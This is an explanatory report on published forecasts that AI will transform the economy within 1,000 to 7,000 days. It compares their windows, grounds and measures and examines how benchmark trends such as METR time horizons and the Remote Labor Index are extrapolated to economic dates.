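# Forecasts that AI will transform the economy within 1,000 to 7,000 days: their grounds and their tests

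## What does it mean to say AI will transform the economy in so many days?

Some technologists, economists and forecasters expect artificial intelligence (AI) to transform the economy within roughly 1,000 to 7,000 days, or 2.7 to 19.2 years. AI here means computer systems that do work which used to need human thought. Counting from 6 December 2026, 1,000 days ends on 1 September 2029 and 7,000 days ends on 4 February 2046.

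The transition window is the period within which a forecaster says AI's main economic effects will occur or become irreversible. Two people can name the same window and still disagree widely, because "AI will transform the economy in 3,000 days" leaves open what should happen by day 3,000, how big a change would count, and how sure the forecaster is.

### Four things a forecast can date

A forecast may give a capability date, by which AI systems can do a stated kind of work; an adoption date, by which people use AI for a stated share of that work; or an impact date, by which a stated change appears in output, jobs or incomes. Some forecasts concern a point of no return, after which nobody could realistically undo the change, even if its effects are not yet visible.

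An invented example shows how far apart these dates can be. Suppose the United States had 100,000 plan examiners, who check drawings for new buildings against local rules. In March 2028 an AI system checks a full set of drawings as accurately as an experienced examiner, and for less money. That is the capability date, about 450 days from December 2026. Little changes at first because state law still requires a licensed human's signature, insurers will not cover a mistake by software, and most towns have years left on the contracts for their records systems. Towns do not use AI for half of all applications until January 2034, about 2,600 days from December 2026. Even then, most examiners keep their jobs and recheck the AI's work, so approvals per hour of human labour barely rise. They double around January 2037, after towns have rewritten their procedures and stopped replacing examiners who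 retire, which gives an impact date of about 3,700 days. The last colleges that train examiners have already closed their courses by mid-2035, when productivity has barely risen. From then on, a town that wanted its human examiners back would have to wait years for them.

Two forecasters could agree on every event in this story, yet one could say 450 days and the other 3,700. National figures would show the change even later. The US labour force numbered 170.5 million in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026), so these examiners would make up about six workers in every ten thousand. AI would have to affect many occupations, or a few very large ones, before a forecaster could date its impact on the whole economy.

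The gaps in the example are made up, and real ones could be much shorter or longer. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, describes a long gap. Factories could get electric motors in the 1880s and 1890s, but US productivity growth did not pick up until the 1920s. The definitions also allow a gap of months.

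Even the date when AI becomes capable enough is hard to define. In *Beyond the AI Hype*, the European think tank CFG looks at capabilities, adoption and impact separately, and notes that AI can be very strong at tasks people find hard and weak at tasks they find easy. It recommends judging AI's potential by what it does best, since users can choose to apply it there. That seems right for a single task, such as predicting the shape of a protein. For a whole occupation, the weak spots matter too, because if AI can't do one step in ten, the employer still needs a person to do it.

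Published statements about AI often switch between dates for its capabilities and dates for its economic effects. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, by the economists Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, opens by describing what may be the most consequential economic transformation since the Industrial Revolution. But the dates it then gives are for capabilities: AI that matches or exceeds human thinking in virtually all domains may emerge within a decade, and some heads of AI companies suggest less than five years. A reader who applies those dates to the economy assumes that adoption and impact take no time.

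### The measures behind an impact date

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a given period, and real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation. Richter's *Economy Is Running Hot on Strong Consumer Spending Growth* (2026) reports the first official estimate of US GDP in the third quarter of 2026, which was $33.0 trillion at an annual rate. Statisticians also quote US quarterly growth at an annual rate, which is how much output would grow if the pace lasted a full year. *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, put real growth at 4.3%, meaning that output rose by about 1.1% in three months. The bureau's first estimate, four weeks earlier, was 3.4%. What counts as normal growth depends on the years chosen. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) gives an average of 3.1% since 1947,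 while Richter gives 2.2% for the last 20 years.

GDP also counts the building of data centres, so AI investment can raise growth before AI has done much work. The effect is smaller than the headline spending figures suggest because, according to Econbrowser, much of the recent spending went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to domestic production.

Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. Drawing on official data, The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that it rose 2.1% in US businesses outside farming over the year to the third quarter of 2026. It has grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

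Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a firm buys more machines and each worker produces more as a result, labour productivity rises. TFP rises only if output grows by more than the extra machines account for, so economists tend to treat it as the nearest thing to a measure of technical progress. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), put TFP growth at 0.8% in 2025 and 0.9% a year since 1987. Labour productivity grew 2.2% in 2025, and the bureau attributed 0.9 points of that to more capital per hour worked, 0.8 to TFP and 0.4 to a more skilled or experienced workforce (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). If a forecast of "higher productivity" doesn't name the measure, a boom in capital spending alone could make it come true.

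Two further measures concern workers. The first, the labour share, is the fraction of output or income that goes to them. It was 53.0% of output in the third quarter of 2026, which The Tribune gives as the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had earlier announced a record low of 52.8% for the second quarter, in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). The bureau must since have revised that figure upwards, so a few tenths of a point are a weak basis for a forecast.

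The labour force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, was 61.8% in November 2026. People who give up looking no longer count as unemployed, so a forecast about AI and jobs that relied on the unemployment rate alone could miss them. That month, the unemployment rate fell slightly to 4% while the labour force shrank by 178,000, IBTimes UK reports.

A general-purpose technology is one used across most of the economy, such as steam power, electricity or the computer. Sytsma adds that it keeps improving and gives people a base for inventing other products and ways of working. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, says that it often also brings a new method of invention. Many economists think AI may be a general-purpose technology, but we can infer little from that about how fast it will transform the economy. Kishtainy reads the history as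 a sign that AI's full economic effect will take time.

### How large a change counts as a transformation

In its modest sense, "transformation" can mean somewhat faster growth. Sytsma cites an estimate that AI will add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth through 2040. If AI added half a point to 2% annual growth, output after 1,000 days would be 1.3% higher than it would otherwise have been. It would be very hard to prove that AI was the reason, since the growth estimate for a single quarter was just revised by 0.9 points. After 7,000 days the gap would be nearly 10%, or about $4.7 trillion a year for the United States at today's prices. That is a large gain, but few people would compare it with the arrival of factories.

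In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. It later found that most people who encountered this definition misunderstood it, partly because it sounds like common talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), on the economics of transformative AI, adds that the transition would be much faster than the agricultural and industrial revolutions were.

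Living standards in advanced economies have risen about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution, according to NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*. For output to rise twentyfold in 7,000 days, it would have to grow about 17% a year for 19 years. For it to rise that much in 1,000 days, it would have to roughly triple every year. So anyone who expects a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution by September 2029 presumably means that it will have begun by then, or is measuring it by something other than output.

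Transformative AI can be defined by its effects or by what it can do. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* explains that the term refers to effects, whereas "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" refer to a system's capabilities. But the page also quotes a more detailed definition by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, which also includes AI that could do the whole job of human scientists in developing some other technology. Under that definition, a forecaster might declare that transformative AI had arrived while GDP was still growing at 2%.

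The most extreme kind of transformation is explosive growth, which means growth many times faster than the recent norm. Writers on the subject often put it at 30% a year or more. The table shows how an economy that starts at $33.0 trillion would grow at four steady rates, leaving out inflation.

| Growth per year | Output after 1,000 days | Output after 7,000 days | US GDP after 7,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
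| 2% | up 5.6% | 1.5 times | $48 trillion |
| 4% | up 11% | 2.1 times | $70 trillion |
| 10% | up 30% | 6.2 times | $205 trillion |
| 30% | up 105% | 153 times | $5,000 trillion |

An economy growing 30% a year doubles in about 965 days, just under the 1,000 days at the short end of the range. Everyone would notice growth like that well before day 1,000. Economists would consider a rise in annual growth from 2% to 4% historic, but after 1,000 days output would be only about 5% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%.

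Some definitions of transformation have little to do with growth. CFG lists several: AI doing most full-time jobs worldwide or earning over half of the world's wages; AI irreversibly changing who holds power, for example through mass surveillance or autonomous weapons; and radical change in "welfare, wealth or power", the broad definition CFG itself adopts. It also mentions a Microsoft threshold of $100 billion in profit, equal to 0.3% of US GDP. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, includes income distribution and decision-making power alongside growth in its nine "Grand Challenges". Workers could reasonably call it a transformation if the labour share fell by ten percentage points, even if GDP grew at an ordinary 2%.

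### Why a date should come with probabilities

Nobody knows when AI will transform the economy, so a complete forecast gives the probability that it will have done so by each date. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance that US growth will have reached a stated level by day 1,000, 25% by day 2,000, 50% by day 4,000, 75% by day 6,500 and 80% by day 7,000. The remaining 20% is the chance that growth will reach that level later or never.

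The median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, here day 4,000, or November 2037. It need not be the most likely date, and the forecaster does not expect the event on that particular day. An average date would be misleading, because no number of days can represent "never". The forecaster puts the middle half of the probability between day 2,000 and day 6,500, so even someone with good judgement should see events fall outside such ranges about half the time. The forecaster gives the event only a 70% chance of happening between day 1,000 and day 7,000.

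"1,000 to 7,000 days" is therefore ambiguous on its own. It might be one person's range, in which case the reader needs to know how much probability lies inside it. It might be the spread of different people's best guesses, which doesn't show how certain each person is. Or it might describe a process that starts around day 1,000 and is complete by day 7,000. A median alone also doesn't show how likely a forecaster thinks an earlier date is. Two forecasters may both give a median of day 4,000 while one puts the chance of the event by day 1,000 at 1% and the other at 20%. For a government deciding what to prepare for by 2029, that difference matters more than the shared median.

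If day 1,000 arrives and nothing has happened, the forecaster above has not been proved wrong, having given that outcome a 90% chance, but must still update the forecast. With the early dates ruled out, the chance of the event by day 7,000 falls from 80% to 78%, and the median moves from day 4,000 to about day 4,500 (assuming an even spread of probability between day 4,000 and day 7,000). A forecast whose date moves a little later as time passes may therefore be honest, but one that slips a full day for every day that passes should raise suspicion unless the forecaster can point to news that justifies it. Telling the two apart requires a written record of the original probabilities and a scoring rule, a formula that grades them against what happened.

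## Who has proposed which durations, and on what grounds?

Published transition windows range from about one to 25 years. Emad Mostaque and Sam Altman count in days. The others speak of years or decades, which this section converts to days, counting from the date of each statement. None of them uses 7,000 days, which is the upper end of this report's range and close to what most people mean by "a couple of decades".

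### One to five years: Musk and Amodei

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX, gave the shortest window. On 24 December 2025 he predicted double-digit economic growth within 12 to 18 months and called triple-digit growth possible in about five years. Both are impact dates. The first window ends on 24 June 2027, after 547 days, and the second on 24 December 2030, after 1,826 days. Triple-digit growth means the economy at least doubles every year, which is well above the usual threshold for explosive growth.

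Musk argues that applied intelligence should be a proxy for economic growth, so a huge increase in applied intelligence should bring a huge increase in growth. That holds only if a shortage of intelligence is what limits the economy, but laws and contracts delayed the plan examiners' towns. The Bureau of Economic Analysis put US growth in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 4.3%. For Musk's first date to hold, growth would have to be more than double that by next summer.

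Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has mostly given dates for AI's effects on jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, traces how his position has changed. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. His main reason, given in a January 2026 essay, is that AI is a "general labor substitute for humans". He expects it to displace less skilled workers first and then more skilled ones, possibly leaving a lasting underclass without jobs or on very low wages. He has also written that AI may make sustained economic growth of 10% to 20% a year possible, but he didn't say when.

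By May 2026 Amodei sounded more hopeful. He said that if AI does 90% of a job, people will spend all their time on the other 10% and produce about ten times as much. Whether they all keep their jobs then depends on demand. If customers want only three times as much, three workers in ten are enough. In June he was gloomier again, suggesting that large, lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology. He gave no new date with either statement.

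The early end of Amodei's window passed in May 2026. US unemployment was 4.2% in June, according to Lichtenberg, and no higher in November. This doesn't refute Amodei's forecast, since he said "could" and gave no probabilities. Lichtenberg also reports that Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that AI had had no significant effect on the US labour market and that he didn't expect it to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. McCrory noted that there is no occupation on the Labor Department's list in which Claude handles every task. This is good evidence about the present, but Amodei's claim concerns systems that people will be using in 2028 or 2030, and McCrory's data can't show what those will do.

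### Mostaque's thousand days

Emad Mostaque managed a hedge fund before he founded Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and he now runs Intelligent Internet. In *The Thousand-Day Window*, the introduction to his book *The Last Economy*, he estimates that people have roughly 1,000 days left to make a meaningful choice about the economy. He writes that it could be 800 or 1,200 days, but not 10,000. Counting from the book's publication on 22 August 2025, 1,000 days end on 18 May 2028, and the range of 800 to 1,200 days runs from 31 October 2027 to 4 December 2028.

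Mostaque's thousand days end in a point of no return, though he says explicitly that he is not predicting a single event. He compares the economy to a pot of water on a stove: someone can still turn down the heat before it boils. If nobody acts, he expects a handful of corporations to control AI while everyone else lives on a basic income.

Mostaque and one of his interviewers have since applied the same number to different predictions. In Intelligent Internet's *The Last Economy*, the blog post announcing the book, Mostaque wrote that intelligence would become abundant "in the next thousand days or so", which is closer to a capability date. Tom Bilyeu, who interviewed him in September 2025, told listeners that AI would make the whole structure of the economy obsolete within 1,000 days, according to the transcript in The Singju Post's *Why GDP & Capitalism Is Obsolete in an AI World* (2025).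 That would be an impact date, and it implies much more change by May 2028 than the book's introduction describes.

Mostaque calls the number his professional estimate, "born from watching the exponential curves of AI capability, cost, and adoption". He doesn't give the curves' present values or growth rates, or the level at which change would become irreversible. He comes closest to deriving the number when he tells Bilyeu that ChatGPT had launched about a thousand days earlier, which is why he asks what will happen in the next thousand. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, 996 days before the book.

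A recognised but very loose rule of thumb is to expect a process to last about as long again as it already has. In the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's version, an observer who arrives at a random moment should assign a 50% probability to the remaining time being between a third of the past duration and three times it. After 996 days, that range is 332 to 2,988 days, much wider than 800 to 1,200. The rule also gives a 9% chance of more than 10,000 days, which Mostaque rules out. Any grounds he has for a narrower range must come from the curves.

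He expects rapid change partly because the hardware already exists. Robots need factories and spare parts, he told the podcast host Nathan Labenz in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Machines Are Taking Our Jobs*, but AI that does office work needs only interfaces and well-designed workflows. He pointed to a new Chinese model small enough to run on an ordinary computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, which he said beat much larger systems on a hard exam. If so, a shortage of data centres would not delay the spread of such AI for long, though redesigning workflows can take years too.

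Mostaque's second reason is falling cost. He told Labenz that the price of having an AI agent build a website, then $20 to $40, would fall tenfold within a year and tenfold again the year after. At that pace, a cost falls about 155-fold in 800 days, 550-fold in 1,000 and 1,900-fold in 1,200. This reasoning has some merit, because when a cost falls that fast, a forecaster can misjudge how far it must fall by a factor of ten and still be only a year out.

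The pace matters much more, and Mostaque's own figures leave it uncertain. In a later interview, *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*, which Shapira published in about April 2026, he put the price of processing a million tokens (short pieces of text) at $600 for GPT-3 and $10 for GPT-5. Those models came out about five years apart, so the price fell by a factor of roughly 2.3 a year. At that rate, a 550-fold fall takes about 2,800 days. But GPT-5 is vastly better than GPT-3, so the price of a fixed level of ability must have fallen faster than the price per token. A forecaster needs to say which of these two prices the forecast depends on.

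Infobae's *Experto en IA advierte que la inteligencia artificial superará a los humanos* (2026) reports Mostaque's estimate that a digital version of a worker could cost about $1,000 a year, and soon $100. Employers in rich countries pay far more than $1,000 a year for an office worker, so the drop to $100 would change few of their decisions. If the AI can do the job, something other than price must account for most of Mostaque's thousand days.

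Mostaque offers the least support for the last curve, adoption, though he does describe a mechanism. He argues that firms hesitate to lay people off but will do so in a recession, and will then use AI instead of rehiring people. This is plausible, and it explains how change could come suddenly after years of little movement. But it also makes the date depend on when the next recession comes, which nobody can predict from trends in AI. Mostaque compares the process to a sandpile that collapses when one last grain lands on it. Physicists use sandpiles as a standard example of a system in which nobody can predict when the next big avalanche will come.

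The book's wider theory doesn't imply a date either. Its central principle is that the systems that last are those whose internal model best matches reality, and Mostaque argues that the mathematics used to train AI also describes firms and markets. He may be right, but a principle about which systems survive implies no timescale unless someone adds how fast firms replace people. When Bilyeu asked him what the mathematics implied about the transition, Mostaque cited the sandpile and the thousand days since ChatGPT. Intelligent Internet promised to provide formal proofs, empirical findings and code later.

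Mostaque also compares AI to the printing press. In 1492 the abbot Johannes Trithemius wrote in praise of scribes, and Mostaque says that within fifty years the rooms where monks copied books were museums. He tells his readers that they are Trithemius but do not have fifty years. The comparison may well show that a skilled trade can vanish while its defenders are still arguing for it, but it is evidence against change as fast as he predicts. Fifty years is over 18,000 days, and Gutenberg was printing by the 1450s, so on this account the copyists lasted nearly ninety years after the press arrived. Mostaque expects AI to go much faster because it replaces thought as well as copying. That might explain a wider effect, but he doesn't show why it would make the change eighteen times as fast.

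His nearer dates have moved later. In September 2025 he told Bilyeu that AI would outdo people at almost all jobs done with keyboard, video and mouse in "probably the next six months or so", which meant by about March 2026. In January 2026 Infobae reported his estimate for most screen-based jobs as two to three years. In about April he told Shapira "a year or two". The two later estimates put the capability date between 2027 and early 2029, up to three years later than he first said.

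Mostaque has not publicly moved his thousand days. Listeners might count to November 2028 from the episode that Metacast's *How AI Could Change Everything in the Next 1,000 Days* (2026) lists for 5 March 2026, but the title isn't his. In the book's epilogue, *The Thousandth Day*, he tells readers that it no longer matters which day they are on. In the conversation with Shapira, he did commit to one number, agreeing that US unemployment would be at least 6.4% by April 2028. This is easier to check than irreversibility because it is a claim about an outcome.

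### Dates for the machines: Aschenbrenner, *AI 2027* and Altman

Several forecasts predict when AI will gain certain abilities, and readers have inferred the economic effects themselves. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work of skilled people, was "strikingly plausible" by 2027, the end of which was about 1,300 days away. He added up three trends: the computing power used for training grows about threefold a year, better algorithms contribute about as much again, and developers keep finding ways to make chatbots able to carry out whole projects. Together, he argued, these trends would produce another leap as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. AI would then take over AI research and make a decade of progress in a year or less.

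*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published on 3 April 2025, follows the same logic month by month. AI takes over programming early in 2027, speeds up research on its own successors and reaches superintelligence, far beyond human ability, around the end of that year, roughly 1,000 days after publication. The authors offered this as one plausible course, and some of them already expected it to take longer. Their December 2025 model put the full automation of programming about three years later than their April model had, mainly because they now expected less help from AI before that point. Forecasts that rely on a feedback loop are very sensitive to such assumptions, because a slower start delays everything after it.

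Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made it common to count in days when he wrote in an essay published on 23 September 2024: "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)" (quoted in Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*). He added that it might take longer. If "a few" means between two and five, the window runs from March 2030 to June 2038, and 3,000 days end on 10 December 2032.

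Altman's forecast in days is for the arrival of superintelligence. The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"* notes that he expected the huge economic gains over the "next couple of decades", which stretches to about 2044. In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman (2024) bases the forecast on the record of deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data. He writes that it worked, that it "got predictably better with scale", and that companies put more and more resources into it. Performance does improve predictably with resources, but converting that relationship into a number of days also requires knowing how fast the resources will grow and how much performance superintelligence needs, and the essay's main argument specifies neither.

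In 2026 Altman revised his views on the economy twice. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* that Altman said in May he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact and had expected it to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. He changed his mind partly because, after handing his messages to an AI as an experiment, he found he cared about dealing with people directly and went back to answering the messages himself.

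Altman went further in August. According to Calcalist, he had thought that software businesses would be "up for grabs right away" after GPT-4 arrived in 2023, and had underestimated how long people keep buying from the same company. "We've all been too ambitious on timelines," he said in the same interview, which The Next Web covers in *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*. His forecasts for adoption and economic impact have therefore slipped, but he gave no new dates. He did not withdraw his forecast for AI capabilities, and said that the best models were about as smart as the smartest people and would soon be smarter.

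### A decade or several

In March 2023 economists at the bank Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years. They based this on the share of existing tasks that AI could do, about a quarter in the United States and Europe, and assumed that most displaced workers would find other jobs. Daron Acemoglu's much lower estimate comes from the same kind of calculation. Goldman Sachs's best-known figure for the United States, about 1.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, applies to the ten years after adoption becomes widespread, so it has no fixed end date. Even if those ten years had begun at publication, they would run to March 2033.

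Rogelberg reports that the bank's chief executive, David Solomon, has separately argued since at least late 2025 that fears of mass unemployment are overblown, and that he points to a 145% rise in US civilian employment since 1962. That period includes the spread of electronics, the personal computer and the internet. None of those technologies was a general substitute for labour, so the record is less reassuring if AI is one.

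Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect the economic effects to take decades. Their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes three stages: inventing AI methods, building useful products, and changing how people and organisations work. They argue that the last stage is slow and sets the pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and that better models do little to shorten it. One of their examples is electricity, which brought factories little benefit until their owners rebuilt them around electric motors. If "decades" means at least two, their window is more than 7,300 days and extends beyond April 2045. Their argument would be much weaker if AI agents could do much of the reorganising themselves, or if new firms built around AI simply replaced the old ones, the latter being roughly what Mostaque expects.

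The economist Nouriel Roubini, known for gloomy predictions, gives an even longer window. IBTimes UK's *'Dr. Doom' Predicts AI Will Force Universal Basic Income Within 25 Years* (2026) reports that he expects AI and automation to replace much of the workforce in 20 to 25 years. Despite the longer window, the change he foresees by 2051 is more drastic than anything in Goldman Sachs's estimate for the next decade.

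### The claims side by side

The table orders the claims by the length of their windows, taking the later end where there is a range.

| Forecaster and date | Claim in brief | What it dates | Days | Window ends | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, December 2025 | Double-digit growth in 12 to 18 months | Impact on output | 365–547 | December 2026 to June 2027 | Growth follows applied intelligence |
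| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Superintelligence around the end of 2027 | Capability | About 1,000 | December 2027 | AI speeds up AI research |
| Mostaque, August 2025 | "Roughly one thousand days" | Point of no return | 800–1,200 | October 2027 to December 2028 | Curves of capability, cost and adoption |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" | Capability | About 1,300 | December 2027 | Trends in computing power and algorithms |
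| Amodei, May 2025 | Unemployment of 10–20% in one to five years | Impact on jobs | 365–1,826 | May 2026 to May 2030 | AI substitutes for labour in general |
| Musk, December 2025 | Triple-digit growth possible in about five years | Impact on output | About 1,826 | December 2030 | Growth follows applied intelligence |
| Goldman Sachs, March 2023 | World output up 7% over ten years | Impact on output | At least 3,650 | March 2033 or later | Share of tasks AI can do |
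| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence in "a few thousand days" | Capability | 2,000–5,000 | March 2030 to June 2038 | Deep learning improves with scale |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025 | Economic effects over decades | Impact on the economy | 7,300 or more | 2045 or later | Organisations change slowly |
| Roubini, July 2026 | Much of the workforce replaced in 20 to 25 years | Impact on jobs | 7,300–9,100 | 2046 to 2051 | AI combined with other automation |

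Most of these people have something to gain from being believed. Rogelberg notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, at estimated valuations of about $1 trillion each, when their chief executives softened their warnings about jobs. Musk's companies sell AI and are developing robots, Mostaque's offers AI systems to governments, and Aschenbrenner runs an investment fund built on his forecast. Goldman Sachs earns fees when companies raise money. Kokotajlo's group relies on donors, and Narayanan and Kapoor have a newsletter and a reputation as sceptics. It's hard to say in which direction these interests bias the forecasts, because a company about to sell shares might want investors to expect AI to transform the economy without voters expecting layoffs.

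Some of the forecasts in the table only appear to disagree. Superintelligence could arrive in 2032, as Altman thinks possible, and still take decades to transform the economy. Since August 2026, Altman has explained the delay much as Narayanan and Kapoor do. Musk's forecast is harder to reconcile with Goldman Sachs's, because a single year of the growth he predicts would add more to output than the bank's economists expected AI to add in ten. Mostaque also has a real disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether a firm that can rent a capable digital worker for $1,000 a year will reorganise itself around that worker in months or in decades.

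## Can trends in AI capability tell us when the economy will change?

Several of the shorter forecast windows depend on a trend in what AI can do. To get a date from such a trend, a forecaster chooses a measure of AI ability, fits a curve to past results, decides what level would be enough to change the economy, and calculates when the curve will reach that level. The first three steps take judgement, and each can move the date by years.

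### Extrapolating the length of tasks

The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long it takes the AI.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how METR estimates it. METR wrote 228 software tasks, each with a program that scores the answer, and timed software engineers on them, typically with about four attempts per task. A task's length is the average time of the successful attempts. Each AI then tries the same tasks several times, and METR fits the curve

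ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(T)

where p is the AI's chance of success and T is the task's length. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when p is one half, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β.

Time horizons have grown very quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts them at 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (Marcus) reports that Claude Mythos, the last model on METR's original chart, reached about 16 hours in May 2026. METR (2026) found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months,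 which is closer to the recent pace.

If the doubling time D stays constant, the time t until AI reaches a target is

t = D × log2(target ÷ current)

Suppose a forecaster expects the economy to change once AI can do software tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 125 times Mythos's 16 hours, or about 7.0 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, AI will reach that level in 28 months, in September 2028. If each takes seven months, it will take 49 months, until June 2030. If tasks of a working month (160 hours) are enough, the dates become June 2027 and April 2028. There is no basis in economics for choosing either a year or a month as the threshold.

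Errors in the starting point have little effect on the forecast date. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. With a four-month doubling time, that would shift the date by less than five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

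The newest models are harder to measure because they solve most of the hard tasks. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range equal to 15 months of progress. METR is also least sure how long the longest tasks take people. As of January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

It's also unclear whether each doubling in task length is an equal gain in capability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks which take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks which take two minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that growth has been exponential so far. But nobody has data on how difficulty rises between a 16-hour task and a 2,000-hour one, and the formula assumes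 that every doubling in between will take equally long.

These horizons are measured at 50% success, and few employers would accept work that fails half the time. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Mythos's horizon at 80% success was only about 4 hours. The 50% and 80% horizons together imply that the odds of success halve each time a task gets twice as long. If that pattern held at higher success rates, Mythos would be 95% reliable on tasks of about 50 minutes and 99% reliable on tasks of about 10 minutes. As Marcus points out, we have no data at those levels, so the true figures could be quite different.

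### Extrapolating the share of paid projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work than software. It uses 240 projects from freelancers, in fields including architecture, graphic design, video, audio and data analysis, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare each AI result with a professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

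The best AI agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. A percentage can't keep doubling, so forecasters often fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that flattens near 100%. On such a curve, the odds, p ÷ (1 − p) for a score p, double at regular intervals. They rose from 0.026 to 0.70 in 13 months, which is 4.8 doublings, or one every 2.7 months. A score of 90% means odds of 9, which would take another 3.7 doublings, so the curve reaches 90% in about ten months, in September 2027. A straight line through the same points rises three percentage points a month and reaches 90% in about sixteen months, in March 2028.

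Two points cannot decide between these curves. A third curve through the same points levels off at 60% and never reaches 90% at all.

Another score comes from July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%. For that month, the straight line gives close to 30% and the logistic curve roughly 20%. Plain exponential growth comes closest, at about 17%, but it would pass 100% in March 2027, which is impossible. The new score is therefore evidence against the straight line, but it does little to show where growth will start to slow.

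The test conditions also changed between scores. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, the July agents worked with a second AI that checked each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, and the other models up to $50. These gains are real, because a customer who gets good work won't mind how the agent produced it. But the average project in the index is worth $600, which limits how much further anyone can raise scores by spending more. The report also notes that projects that take people longer were not reliably harder for AI, so METR's measure may not carry over to work outside software.

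Other work shows a much slower trend. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged how well AI did text-based tasks from their occupations. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. At that pace the odds of success double about every two years, compared with every 2.7 months on the Remote Labor Index. The paper projects 88% to 97% success on most text tasks by 2030, at "minimally sufficient quality". It also finds that AI tends to improve gradually across many tasks at once and rarely jumps ahead in a narrow set. If so, there may be no single date on which AI becomes able to do office work.

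### From test scores to usable work

We could forecast benchmark scores perfectly and still learn little about the economy if employers couldn't use the models' work. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). No model met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

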